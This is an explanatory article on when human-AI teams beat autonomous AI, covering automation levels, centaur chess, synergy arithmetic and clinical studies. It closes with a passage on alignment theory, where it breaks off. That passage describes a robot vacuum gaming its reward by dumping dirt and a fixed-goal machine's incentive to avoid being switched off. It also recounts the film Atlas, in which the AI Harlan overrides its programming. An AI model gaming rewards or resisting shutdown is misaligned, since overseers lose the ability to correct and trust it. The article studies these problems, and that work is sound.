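# Human-AI teams as an alternative to autonomous AI in high-stakes work

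## What a human-AI team is and what it replaces

In a human-AI team, a person and an AI system work on the same task, and the person makes the decision or shares in it. The alternative is an autonomous system, which decides and acts within its task without a person approving or continuously watching what it does. Hospitals face this choice when they buy software that reads scans, carmakers when they decide whether a driver must keep watching the road, and armies when they buy weapons that can pick targets. Companies face it when they let AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal) work on their servers. The case for a team is that a person may catch what the machine misses, but the same person may also overrule the machine when it is right, accept its errors, or take too long.

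### The film *Atlas* and its three claims

The Netflix film *Atlas* (2024) dramatises the case for human-AI teams. Atlas Shepherd is an analyst who distrusts AI. Harlan, a humanoid AI that her mother built, led a machine revolt and fled into space, and 28 years later Atlas joins a mission to capture Harlan. The mission goes wrong on arrival, and she survives by climbing into an armoured suit that runs an AI called Smith. The suit works best through a "neural link" between the pilot's brain and the software. According to KQED's review, the link would combine her analytical skill with Smith's access to data. She refuses it at first but has accepted it completely by the final fight, in which the pair defeat Harlan.

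Atlas's refusal goes back to an earlier time when she linked her mind with Harlan's, using the same kind of device that wins the last battle. According to DiLillo (2024), in *Inside the Explosive Ending of Atlas*, Netflix's own guide to the plot, that earlier link gave Harlan the capacity to override its programming. Harlan's makers had built it to protect humanity from risk, but it concluded that humanity was the risk and started the war.

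The story rests on three claims that people can test in real life. The first is that a person and an AI together can do what neither could do alone. The second is that the person's distrust is the main thing in the way; DiLillo calls it "perhaps the biggest obstacle" that Atlas faces. The third is that an AI joined to a person is safer than an AI acting by itself. The film's back story conflicts with this third claim, since Harlan became dangerous through a link with a person. Alignment theorists have a more careful version of the claim in the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a machine tries to serve a person's goals while being uncertain what they are.

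Most critics disliked the film. In *Netflix's Atlas is the sort of film Elon Musk would love*, Chilton objects to its message as well as its script, calling it "propaganda", a story about overcoming a prejudice that the plot has already shown to be justified. He has a point, since Harlan kills millions of people before the heroine is expected to let go of her distrust. The screenwriter, Aron Eli Coleite, grants in Script Magazine's *The Soul in the Machine* that the film takes "a more optimistic stance on AI", but he says its theme is human loneliness and the need to let others in. Gregory James Cohan, who voices Smith, told Netflix that his character earns trust by opening up to Atlas. People make friends this way, but it is a poor guide to software, because the pilot can't judge from a machine's apparent openness how often it is wrong. Smith's habit of stating the precise odds at every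 step would help her more, provided the odds were accurate.

### Who gets a say, and when

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. Many systems replace only part of what the person did, and engineers classify them by when the person can still affect the outcome.

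With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete an action or decision until a person contributes to it or approves it. A program that drafts prescriptions works this way if the pharmacy receives nothing until a doctor signs. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a car steers and brakes on a motorway while the driver sits ready to take over. A driverless taxi that nobody continuously watches from a control room is an autonomous system.

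People had jobs monitoring machines long before AI agents existed. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of positions that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". These operators have to stay alert through uneventful hours and then respond quickly and well when something happens.

The best-known scale of these arrangements has ten levels of automation and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) work on remotely operated underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Later writers have reworded the levels slightly. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a set of options, at level 3 it narrows the set, and at level 4 it suggests a single option. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the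 person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if its own rules call for it. At level 10 it does the whole job and ignores the person.

The human is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. If the person is distracted, asleep or slow, a level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system goes ahead.

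A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four functions, each with its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A hospital could automate the collection and analysis of scans almost completely and still leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. They also argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so designers should ask how a system affects the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. The loss of a person's own skill after a period of working with a machine's help is now called deskilling.

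Human-factors researchers disagree about how much such models predict. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with Kaber, shared his doubt that these models describe what operators do in complex systems, and his frustration at the gap between the predictions and real life. The levels are more useful for naming a design than for predicting how well people will work with it.

A level also doesn't show whether the person knows anything the machine doesn't. For example, two doctors might both work at level 5. One has examined the patient and heard about a drug reaction that isn't in the records, and she compares the program's suggestion with her own view. The other sees only the suggestion and an "approve" button. A rule that only requires a human in the loop treats them as the same, even though only the first doctor adds information. The second can still refuse the suggestion, and will probably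 be blamed if things go wrong, but he has little basis for refusing.

### From Licklider to the chess centaurs

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave the classic statement of the hope that people and computers would each contribute something different in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He had kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding data, converting them into comparable form and plotting graphs. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but proposed that computers take over this routine work while people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. People would also handle very improbable situations for which nobody had written a program.

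Licklider distinguished this partnership from what he called "humanly extended machines", in which operators mostly do what engineers could not feasibly automate. He regarded such systems as failed attempts at full automation, and the doctor with only an "approve" button would fit his description. He did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He conceded that machines might one day outdo the human brain at most of its functions, and thought the period of close cooperation before then might last 10 years or 500.

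Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, proposed the next year that people and machines play as partners. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he recalls the first such match, against Veselin Topalov, in which each player had a PC beside him. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3 because the machines cancelled his advantage in calculation.

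In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and programs. Several grandmasters entered with strong computers, but two American amateurs using three computers won. Garry Kasparov attributed their success to their skill at getting the programs to analyze the right positions deeply. He concluded that a good process could make up for weaker players and weaker hardware. Such teams became known as centaurs. According to *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, the person's job was often to choose between programs when they recommended different moves.

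Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, count eight freestyle chess events between 2005 and 2008 and report that centaurs (human-computer teams) consistently took first place, although programs were already stronger than any human. Evidence from the moves themselves is more mixed. Regan, in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 freestyle performances and a similar number by engines playing alone in the same period. Freestyle entrants filled 85 of the top 100 places for agreement with Stockfish's preferred moves, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'.

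The advantage then shrank, first in faster games. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) reported that the best teams had beaten engines at ninety minutes a game around 2008 but might no longer do so, while people still seemed to help in correspondence chess, where a move can take a day. Correspondence players may legally use engines, so their championship has long been a test of human-computer play. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world title, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that he once won games with prepared moves that the engines of the day could not find. Neural-network engines removed most of that advantage within about two years, and he took the title with just two wins, one of which came from a clerical error.

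The following final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, attributes all ten wins to the sudden death of one player. Ten of the other players shared the title. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, estimates that draws now make up around 98 per cent of games in many correspondence tournaments. Organisers have begun to test a scoring system that gives more points for some draws than for others.

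All those draws suggest that no finalist could add enough to beat another finalist's machine. They don't prove that people contribute nothing, because perfect play by both sides may end in a draw and the championship has no engine-only entry for comparison. Software has also taken over choosing between programs. Marginal Revolution describes a system from Zahavy and colleagues that combines up to ten chess-playing AIs and plays better than DeepMind's AlphaZero does alone.

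A simulation by Shoresh and Loewenstein offers one explanation of how a partnership's advantage can fade. They paired Maia, a chess program that imitates human players, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" picked one of their moves. With partners of roughly equal strength, Maia alone scored 0.40 against a common opponent and Leela 0.35, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A manager trained to recognise which partner suited which position raised the score to 0.54. As the researchers used stronger versions of Leela, the gain shrank and then disappeared. Yet an "oracle" manager, which could simulate how the game would continue after each choice, still gained considerably from very unequal pairs. The weaker partner had better moves in a few important positions, but no realistic manager could tell which ones. Maia is only a stand-in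 for a person, and it played without looking ahead, so the result is only suggestive about human-AI teams.

Lessons from chess may not fully carry over to other work. Kasparov notes in the same essay that both players in a chess game have all the information all the time. A grandmaster therefore cannot know a fact about the position that the engine lacks, whereas a doctor can talk to the patient and may learn something the AI does not have. This difference equally limits what the centaurs' earlier success and later decline imply for medicine. Anyone who cited the 2005 tournament as a model for the future of work has to consider the 2025 final as well.

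### Better than the person, or better than both

Freestyle chess let engines enter on their own. Many studies of human-AI work have no such AI-alone arm, in which the AI does the task without a person. Without one, a study can show augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone, but not synergy, where the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Many papers call the second result complementarity.

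Suppose that doctors working alone diagnose 70 of 100 patients correctly, a program working alone gets 90 right, and doctors using the program get 80. A trial that compared only the doctors with and without the program would find a gain of ten patients, which is called augmentation. But there is no synergy, because the program alone would have got another ten right. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found augmentation on average, but not synergy.

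Which test to apply depends on what would happen without the team. The hospital needs to test for augmentation if nobody is willing or allowed to let the program work alone, and for synergy if that is a real option. The film claims synergy when it says the pair can do what neither could do alone, and comparing the pair with an unaided Atlas would not establish that.

In at least ten of the example's 100 cases, the program was right and the doctor using it still reached the wrong answer. This is under-reliance, the tendency to reject a machine's output when it is right. The opposite is automation bias, the tendency to accept incorrect output. *Atlas* treats distrust as the obstacle, which accounts for only under-reliance. People who are persuaded to trust a system more will accept more of its mistakes as well as more of its correct answers, unless they also get better at telling the two apart.

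### What makes a setting high-stakes

In high-stakes work, unlike in chess, harm may be irreversible, the time to act may be short, and dangerous events may be rare. These conditions favor different team designs.

The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to require human approval before the system acts, since a person can't veto a drug that is already in the patient's bloodstream or a missile that has already hit. But requiring approval makes less sense when there is little time to act. The 2013 discussion of freestyle chess treated it as clear that a person adds nothing when a whole game lasts thirty or sixty seconds, and Licklider imagined a commander whose battle is over before the computer has helped him with the second step of his plan.

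Rare events are the hardest of the three to design for. Licklider wanted people on hand for them because each is very unlikely, but the chance that one of them will happen is often too large to neglect. An operator who meets an emergency once in ten years gets almost no practice at handling it, and researchers have almost no data to study. A trial on several hundred ordinary cases can measure the team's average accuracy quite well but provide very little evidence about how the team would handle the emergency that the designers kept a person there for.

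## The mathematics of when a team beats its best member

Suppose a person answers 75 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI answers 90 per cent. Suppose too that their errors are independent, meaning that the person is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, both are right on 675 and both are wrong on 25. They disagree on the other 300, where the AI is right 225 times and the person 75 times.

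If the team accepts every answer that the person and the AI agree on, its score depends on how it settles the 300 disagreements. Always siding with the AI settles 225 of them correctly and gives the AI's score of 900. To beat the AI, the team has to settle more than 225 of the 300 (75 per cent) correctly. Tossing a coin would settle about 150 correctly, for a total of about 825, which beats the person but not the AI. A team that settled every disagreement correctly would score 975, the most it could get by choosing between the two answers, because both are wrong on the other 25 questions.

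If the AI is instead right 99 per cent of the time, it and the person disagree on 2,550 out of 10,000 questions, and the person is right on only 75 of those. The team has to settle about 97 per cent of the disagreements correctly just to match the AI, and settling all of them correctly would add only three-quarters of a percentage point. If the person and the AI were equally accurate, the team would beat both by settling more than half of their disagreements correctly.

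### Good and bad overrides

The same condition is easier to check by counting overrides. Each time the team follows the person against the AI, it gains a correct answer if the AI was wrong and loses one if the AI was right. The team beats the AI when the good overrides outnumber the bad ones.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this kind of counting into a general theory. For each case, they record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. The table lists these patterns with counts from two of the paper's clinical datasets.

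| Person at first | AI | Final decision | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | kept a shared right answer | 947 | 6,464 |
| right | right | wrong | dropped a shared right answer | 11 | 173 |
| right | wrong | right | good override of the AI | 202 | 954 |
| right | wrong | wrong | bad switch to the AI | 21 | 540 |
| wrong | right | right | good switch to the AI | 46 | 827 |
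| wrong | right | wrong | bad override of the AI | 238 | 251 |
| wrong | wrong | right | corrected a shared wrong answer | 1 | 245 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | kept a shared wrong answer | 82 | 1,126 |

Human correction holds when the AI is wrong more often than right in cases where the final decision follows the person over the AI. In the table, this means that good overrides outnumber bad ones. Algorithmic correction holds when the person is wrong more often than right in cases where the final decision follows the AI over the person, which means that good switches outnumber bad ones.

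The main theorem covers teams that accept every answer the person and the AI agree on. Such a team achieves synergy if and only if both human correction and algorithmic correction hold. This is because the team and the AI get the same result whenever the team follows the AI, so the team's score exceeds the AI's by the number of good overrides minus the number of bad ones. Likewise, the team's score exceeds the person's by the number of good switches minus the number of bad ones. Synergy requires both differences to be positive.

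When one partner is more accurate than the other, a team that beats the stronger partner also beats the weaker one, so only one condition needs checking. That condition is human correction if the AI is stronger and algorithmic correction if the person is stronger.

People sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI shared, and a more general version of the theorem allows for this. Write each pattern as three digits for the person, the AI and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and let P be the share of cases that follow a pattern:

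- team's accuracy − AI's accuracy = [P(101) − P(010)] + [P(001) − P(110)]
- team's accuracy − person's accuracy = [P(011) − P(100)] + [P(001) − P(110)]

The last bracket is the same in both lines. It is the share of cases in which the team corrected a mistake that the human and the AI had both made, minus the share in which it dropped a right answer that both had given.

A hospital can use this arithmetic to decide what to count, but not to predict before a trial whether its doctors will make more good overrides than bad ones. The arithmetic also shows that "appropriate reliance", a popular target for training, isn't the same as synergy. Appropriate reliance means that people accept the AI's correct answers more often than they reject them, and reject its wrong answers more often than they accept them. A person working with the AI that is right 99 per cent of the time might accept nine in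 ten of its correct answers when they disagree, and never give up a correct answer of their own. This person easily meets the definition. Yet out of 10,000 questions they would make about 247 bad overrides and only 75 good ones, and the team would score 97.3 per cent instead of 99.

### What seven clinical datasets show

In all seven datasets that Campagner and colleagues examined, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, then made a final decision. In the knee study, 12 radiologists read 120 MRI scans. They were right 76 per cent of the time alone and 77 per cent with help, while the AI alone was right 80 per cent of the time. This is augmentation without synergy. The team didn't beat the AI because the radiologists overrode it wrongly 238 times and correctly only 202 times. When the radiologists and the AI disagreed, the AI was right 56 per cent of the time, but the final decision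 was right only 49 per cent of the time.

In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of lesions. The doctors alone were right 77 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the doctors with the AI 80 per cent. The doctors overrode the AI correctly 954 times and wrongly 251 times, so the team easily beat the AI. The doctors' own score was harder to beat because they were more accurate than the AI. The team beat it because the doctors switched to the AI's answer correctly 827 times and wrongly 540 times.

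Synergy appeared in three of the seven datasets: the colorectal study, a study of spinal X-rays with a gain of about nine percentage points, and a study of ulcerative colitis with a gain of about one and a half points. The colitis doctors achieved their gain even though they did not rely on the AI appropriately, rejecting correct advice 345 times and accepting it only 174 times. In the other four datasets, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and human correction failed in all four.

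Campagner and colleagues call this failure a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can lead users to rely on it too much, suppressing the human corrections that synergy requires. By their own counts across the four failures, however, doctors switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 169 times, but kept a wrong answer when the AI was right 1,339 times. That looks much more like under-reliance than automation bias. A simpler explanation, as in the worked example, is that the more accurate the AI is, the more often a person who overrides it will be wrong, unless the person becomes choosier about when to do so.

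Doctors who never overrode the AI would have matched its score in all four studies but could not have beaten it. To beat it, they needed to recognise when to override it. The psychologist Paul Meehl called these "broken leg" cases, as when a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema but his friend knows he has just broken his leg.

These seven datasets are a weak basis for generalising. Five used a simulated AI, so the pattern of its mistakes depended on how the researchers built the simulation. Both studies with a real AI found synergy. Six of the seven datasets come from Cabitza and Campagner's own earlier work. Some totals also don't match the described study designs. The knee counts add up to 1,548 readings, but 12 radiologists reading 120 scans would produce 1,440, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The doctors also answered each case twice, so a second look may account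 for part of the gain. In the colorectal study, they corrected 245 of their mistakes even though the AI had made the same ones.

### Error correlation

Errors were independent in the worked example, but real partners often find the same cases hard. Error correlation, which measures this overlap, is 0 when the errors are independent, positive when the two tend to fail on the same cases, and negative when each tends to be right where the other is wrong. In the next table, the person stays at 75 per cent and the AI at 90 per cent, again for 1,000 questions, and only the correlation changes.

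| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Share of disagreements to settle correctly | Best possible team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.19 | 0 | 100 | 250 | over 71% | 100% |
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 225 | over 75% | 97.5% |
| 0.30 | 64 | 36 | 186 | over 84% | 93.6% |
| 0.58 | 100 | 0 | 150 | impossible | 90% |

A correlation of 0.58 is the highest that these two accuracies allow. At that point the person is wrong on every question the AI gets wrong, so the team cannot beat the AI, however it settles disagreements. Teamwork can also create correlation, for example when an AI sees the doctor's first answer and copies it.

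Steyvers and colleagues (2022) developed an influential statistical model of when a team beats its best member, which combines a person's answer and confidence with an AI's. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026), the model implies conditions under which a person paired with an AI outperforms a team of several people or several AIs. A second AI adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and a less accurate person may add more by making different ones. Low correlation between members' errors is necessary in this model but not sufficient, because the team still has to work out whom to believe.

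In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a correlation threshold above which no rule that combines the two answers using each side's stated confidence can achieve synergy. They reason that as correlation rises, more of the disagreements are cases where both sides are close to guessing, and in those cases confidence doesn't indicate which one to follow.

The threshold is much less secure than the reasoning behind it. Guo and colleagues describe the threshold in words as roughly equal to the partners' accuracy, so two partners who are each right 80 per cent of the time need a correlation below 0.8. But they also say that near-perfect partners need a correlation near zero, which cannot be true if the threshold rises with accuracy. A footnote restricts the formula to partners who do little better than chance. This restriction matters a great deal because,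 for two partners of equal accuracy *a*, the formula reduces to *a*²/(1 − *a*). This equals 0.5 at chance but exceeds 1, the highest possible correlation, once accuracy passes about 62 per cent, so the formula gives no usable limit at the accuracies found in clinical work.

Their data do support the theory's general direction. They analysed 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model on a task of sorting pictures into 16 categories. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 per cent on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gains were also larger when the partners differed more in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The theory covers only combining existing answers, so the limit doesn't apply if a doctor and an AI talk a case through and arrive at a diagnosis that neither had proposed.

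Byun and Wilder measured how closely the errors in human forecasts correlate with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, counting both the size and direction of each error. The correlation was 0.22 for predictions of effect sizes in 43 social science experiments, and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. The second figure is somewhat suspect because the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, while answering "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question would give an error of only 0.25.

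The researchers also tried to lower the correlation by changing the model's instructions, but it turned from positive to negative in only one of 12 combinations of task and instruction, when they asked for contrarian reasoning on the social science experiments. The model's own forecasts got worse, with average squared error rising from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but combining them with the human forecasts worked better than under any other instruction. The combination improved on the human forecasts alone by only about 6 per cent. Even so, the result suggests that a team may do better with a less accurate AI if its errors differ more from the humans' errors.

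Byun and Wilder add another reason why positive correlation is a problem in practice. Someone who knows exactly how good an AI is can benefit from any new information in its predictions, but in their model, someone with only a rough idea of its quality can be sure of benefiting if the errors are negatively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, that guarantee requires the AI to be better or the person to be worse, in proportion to the correlation. The model compares the team with the person alone, so it guarantees augmentation rather than synergy.

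### Counting the same evidence twice

People and AIs often share errors because they share evidence. A doctor and a diagnostic program may both rely on the same blood test, and the doctor may not realise it. If a patient has a 10 per cent chance of a disease (odds of 1 to 9) and a positive test multiplies the odds by six, the chance rises to 40 per cent. If the doctor then hears that the AI also suspects the disease, and treats this as fresh evidence of the same strength, the doctor will multiply the odds by six again and put the chance at 80 per cent, when it is still 40 per cent.

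Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mistake, which they call correlation neglect, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, the outcome depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. When the overlap is small, even people who double-count the shared information benefit from the AI, and the team beats both partners until the AI becomes good enough to do better alone. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, so it is better to withhold its advice until it improves. When the overlap is large, assistance is never the best option, and as the AI improves, the best decision-maker changes directly from the unaided person to the AI alone.

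In all three situations, the AI acting alone eventually outperforms the team if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Amin and colleagues take this modeling result as a reason to teach people to use AI better. But the assumption that people don't improve is plausible for a hospital whose software improves every few months while its staff receive one training session.

The case for teams is strongest when the partners' evidence doesn't overlap. Amin and colleagues give the example of a very rare disease, where treatment requires a fairly confident diagnosis. Suppose the disease affects 1 patient in 100, the doctor's bedside observations multiply the odds by ten, and the AI's separate analysis of past records also multiplies them by ten. Either alone would put the chance of disease at about 9 per cent, but together they raise it to about 50 per cent. If the threshold for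 treatment is 40 per cent, the doctor or the AI alone would send the patient home, while the team would correctly begin treatment.

No rule that picks one of the two answers could do this, since both answers are "no". Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves more generally that a team that only selects between its members' answers can never beat a hypothetical judge who always picks the better one. Beating that judge is a much stricter standard than synergy, which only requires beating the better member's average. In the worked example, the team could reach 975 correct answers by selection but would need only 901 for synergy.

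### Why no fixed rule always works

If a designer skips this measurement and chooses a rule in advance, such as averaging the two probabilities or following whoever is more confident, the team can be less accurate than its *worse* member. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) calls a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worse partner, whatever the cases are like. It proves that any reliable rule must always follow the same partner, except when the other is completely certain. The proof assumes that both partners are calibrated, which means that among the cases to which a partner gives a 70 per cent chance of "yes", the answer is "yes" in 70 per cent.

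The proof constructs cases in which any other rule fails, and it works with small numbers, such as 11 patients, two of them healthy and nine ill.

| Patients | Truth | AI's probability of illness | Doctor's probability of illness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | healthy | 80% | 33% | 57% |
| 8 | ill | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | ill | 100% | 33% | 67% |

Both partners are calibrated. The AI gives ten patients an 80 per cent chance of illness and eight of them are ill, while the doctor gives three patients a one-in-three chance and one of them is ill. Acting alone, the AI wrongly calls the two healthy patients ill, and the doctor wrongly calls one ill patient healthy. The averaging rule calls everybody ill and makes two mistakes. If we add another 11 patients with the doctor's and the AI's numbers swapped, the AI and the doctor each make three mistakes over all 22 patients, while averaging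 and following the more confident partner each produce four.

A rule that answered "healthy" whenever one partner said 80 per cent and the other said 33 would get all 22 patients right. But in another hospital the patients with that combination might all be ill, and the team can't tell from the two probabilities alone which hospital it is in. The team knows how often each partner is right when it says 80 per cent, but not how often that partner is right when it says 80 per cent and the other says 33.

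The exception for complete certainty suggests a modest form of teamwork, in which one partner decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. Being 95 per cent sure isn't enough to step in, because a partner who is right 95 per cent of the time overall may be right less often when the two disagree. Few people are ever justified in being completely certain, although a doctor who sees that the scan belongs to another patient comes close.

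The theorem is about worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It concerns yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy. If the team instead reports a probability scored by squared error, averaging is never worse than the worse partner. Peng and colleagues identify two ways to do better than the theorem allows. One requires the partners' errors to be independent. Independence explains why a majority vote of many jurors can outperform each juror, but nobody can guarantee that a doctor and an AI will err independently. The other is to record both partners' answers and the correct answers on the same cases, then learn from that record when to trust each partner.

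### Deferral

Deferral uses such a record to divide the work. The AI decides some cases and passes the others to a person, who decides them without seeing the AI's answer. Campagner and colleagues credit Madras and colleagues' *Predict Responsibly* (2018) with proposing the approach and first analysing its effect on human-AI teams. The "manager" in Shoresh and Loewenstein's chess simulation had a related task, learning which program suited which position.

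Deferral can produce synergy without anyone settling a disagreement. In the earlier example, the person is right 75 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent. Suppose that a fifth of the cases are unusual, and that the AI is right on 97 per cent of the ordinary cases but only 62 per cent of the unusual ones, while the person is right on 75 per cent of both. If the AI can recognise the unusual cases and pass them on, the team is right 92.6 per cent of the time, and the person handles only a fifth of the cases.

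The gain depends on the person being better than the AI at some recognisable type of case. Donahue and colleagues (2022), whose results Ferrario summarises, modelled teams whose error rate on each type of case lies between those of their members. They proved that synergy is impossible in this model if one partner is at least as good as the other on every type, or if both partners have the same error rates on all types.

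Finding the best division of cases between the AI and the human is a hard computational problem. The AI and the deferral rule, which decides which cases go to the human, affect each other. An AI that will never see the unusual cases should concentrate on the ordinary ones, but which cases count as unusual depends on what the AI has learned. Guo and colleagues report that Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derived mathematical bounds for learning to defer, and that Mozannar and colleagues (2023) proved that finding the optimal pair of AI and deferral rule is NP-hard. No known method is guaranteed to solve large NP-hard problems both exactly and quickly. Developers can still build systems using approximations, but they may not be able to promise that the division is the best possible.

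High-stakes work raises more practical worries. As Amin and colleagues note, these methods treat the person's behaviour as fixed, but a doctor who receives only the strange cases may get tired, or become worse at recognising an ordinary one. The person also never sees the cases the AI keeps, so in the example nobody can notice the 3 per cent of ordinary cases that the AI gets wrong. A person who reviewed every case might catch some of those errors, but would also override some of the AI's correct decisions.

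### Whether synergy is the right thing to measure

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise more philosophical objections to synergy. It compares a team only with its own members, so a bad doctor and a bad program can achieve it and still be bad together. If they are right 55 and 60 per cent of the time alone and 62 per cent together, they have synergy, but patients shouldn't rely on them. Researchers can establish synergy only once they know the correct answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whose judgment to trust about a current patient. An overall gain may also hide worse results for some groups of patients. Reporting only whether a team has synergy leaves out how large the gain was and how much extra work it took.

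They reply by keeping synergy but giving it a smaller role. They draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, a record of synergy is evidence that a way of working together is reliable, because it shows the partners correcting each other's mistakes. A patient can reasonably give weight to that record without knowing how the program works. Validation on new patients, staff training and monitoring after installation also count as evidence.

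Synergy, then, is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A person who always follows an AI that never errs would be perfectly reliable, even though no team can beat that AI. Ferrario and colleagues also describe a forensic examiner who uses a validated program to compare voices. The examiner and the program usually agree, and working through each case together improves accuracy only slightly, while the extra documentation delays trials. The laboratory can be highly reliable without pursuing more synergy.

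To handle such cases, they propose subtracting the cost of teamwork from its benefit. The net gain is Δ − λ*c*, where Δ is the reduction in error compared with the better partner, *c* is the cost in time or money, and λ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that the institution considers worthwhile. If a hospital requires one fewer error per 1,000 cases for every ten hours of doctors' time, a team that takes 80 hours to prevent five errors isn't worth having. The formula doesn't determine λ, and a hospital and a patient might choose very different values.

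The reply seems right, although most of the objection still stands. It also means that evidence of synergy can go out of date. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a software update, a change in the mix of patients, or learning by the staff can all undermine a past record. A hospital that counted its good and bad overrides last year would have to count them again after installing a new version of the program.

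## Why alignment theory gives the machine a reason to defer

Counting good and bad overrides makes sense only when people agree on what the right answer is. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, worry that a machine can be very good at pursuing the wrong goal, in which case greater accuracy makes things worse. A person working with the machine may notice this and correct the goal, but nobody is there to do so if the machine acts alone.

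Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose designer rewards it for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Its score would be high, but anyone watching could see the problem. The paper also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if we can't interfere with a machine, "we had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one we want.

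One remedy is to have the machine infer the goal by watching people, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in it. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by giving the robot the permanent goal of serving the person. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes people behave as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare beans are.

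### A game with one shared score

Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the standard form of the assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot. At the start, chance picks what the human wants, written θ, from a set of possibilities. The human sees θ and the robot doesn't, although both know how likely each possibility was. On every turn both players see the state of the world, each chooses an action, and each sees what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Together they try to maximise

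E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ],

the expected total of the rewards R over all turns t, where s is the state, a^H and a^R are the two actions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

The robot's score depends on the person's wishes, which it doesn't know, so information about them is valuable to it. It can raise its score by watching the person, asking a question, or trying something and waiting for a reaction, and nobody has to program these habits separately. The person also has a reason to teach the robot, even when teaching requires some sacrifice.

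The paper illustrates this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her items are worth 1.00, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

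A machine can misread people if it assumes they are only trying to do the task well. In a simulation with 500 randomly chosen goals, a robot did better when the simulated human gave instructive demonstrations than when she only collected as much reward as she could.

### The off-switch calculation

By the same reasoning, a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent itself from being switched off, since, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would do better by leaving its off switch alone. Their robot can act at once and bypass the human, announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off for a payoff of 0.

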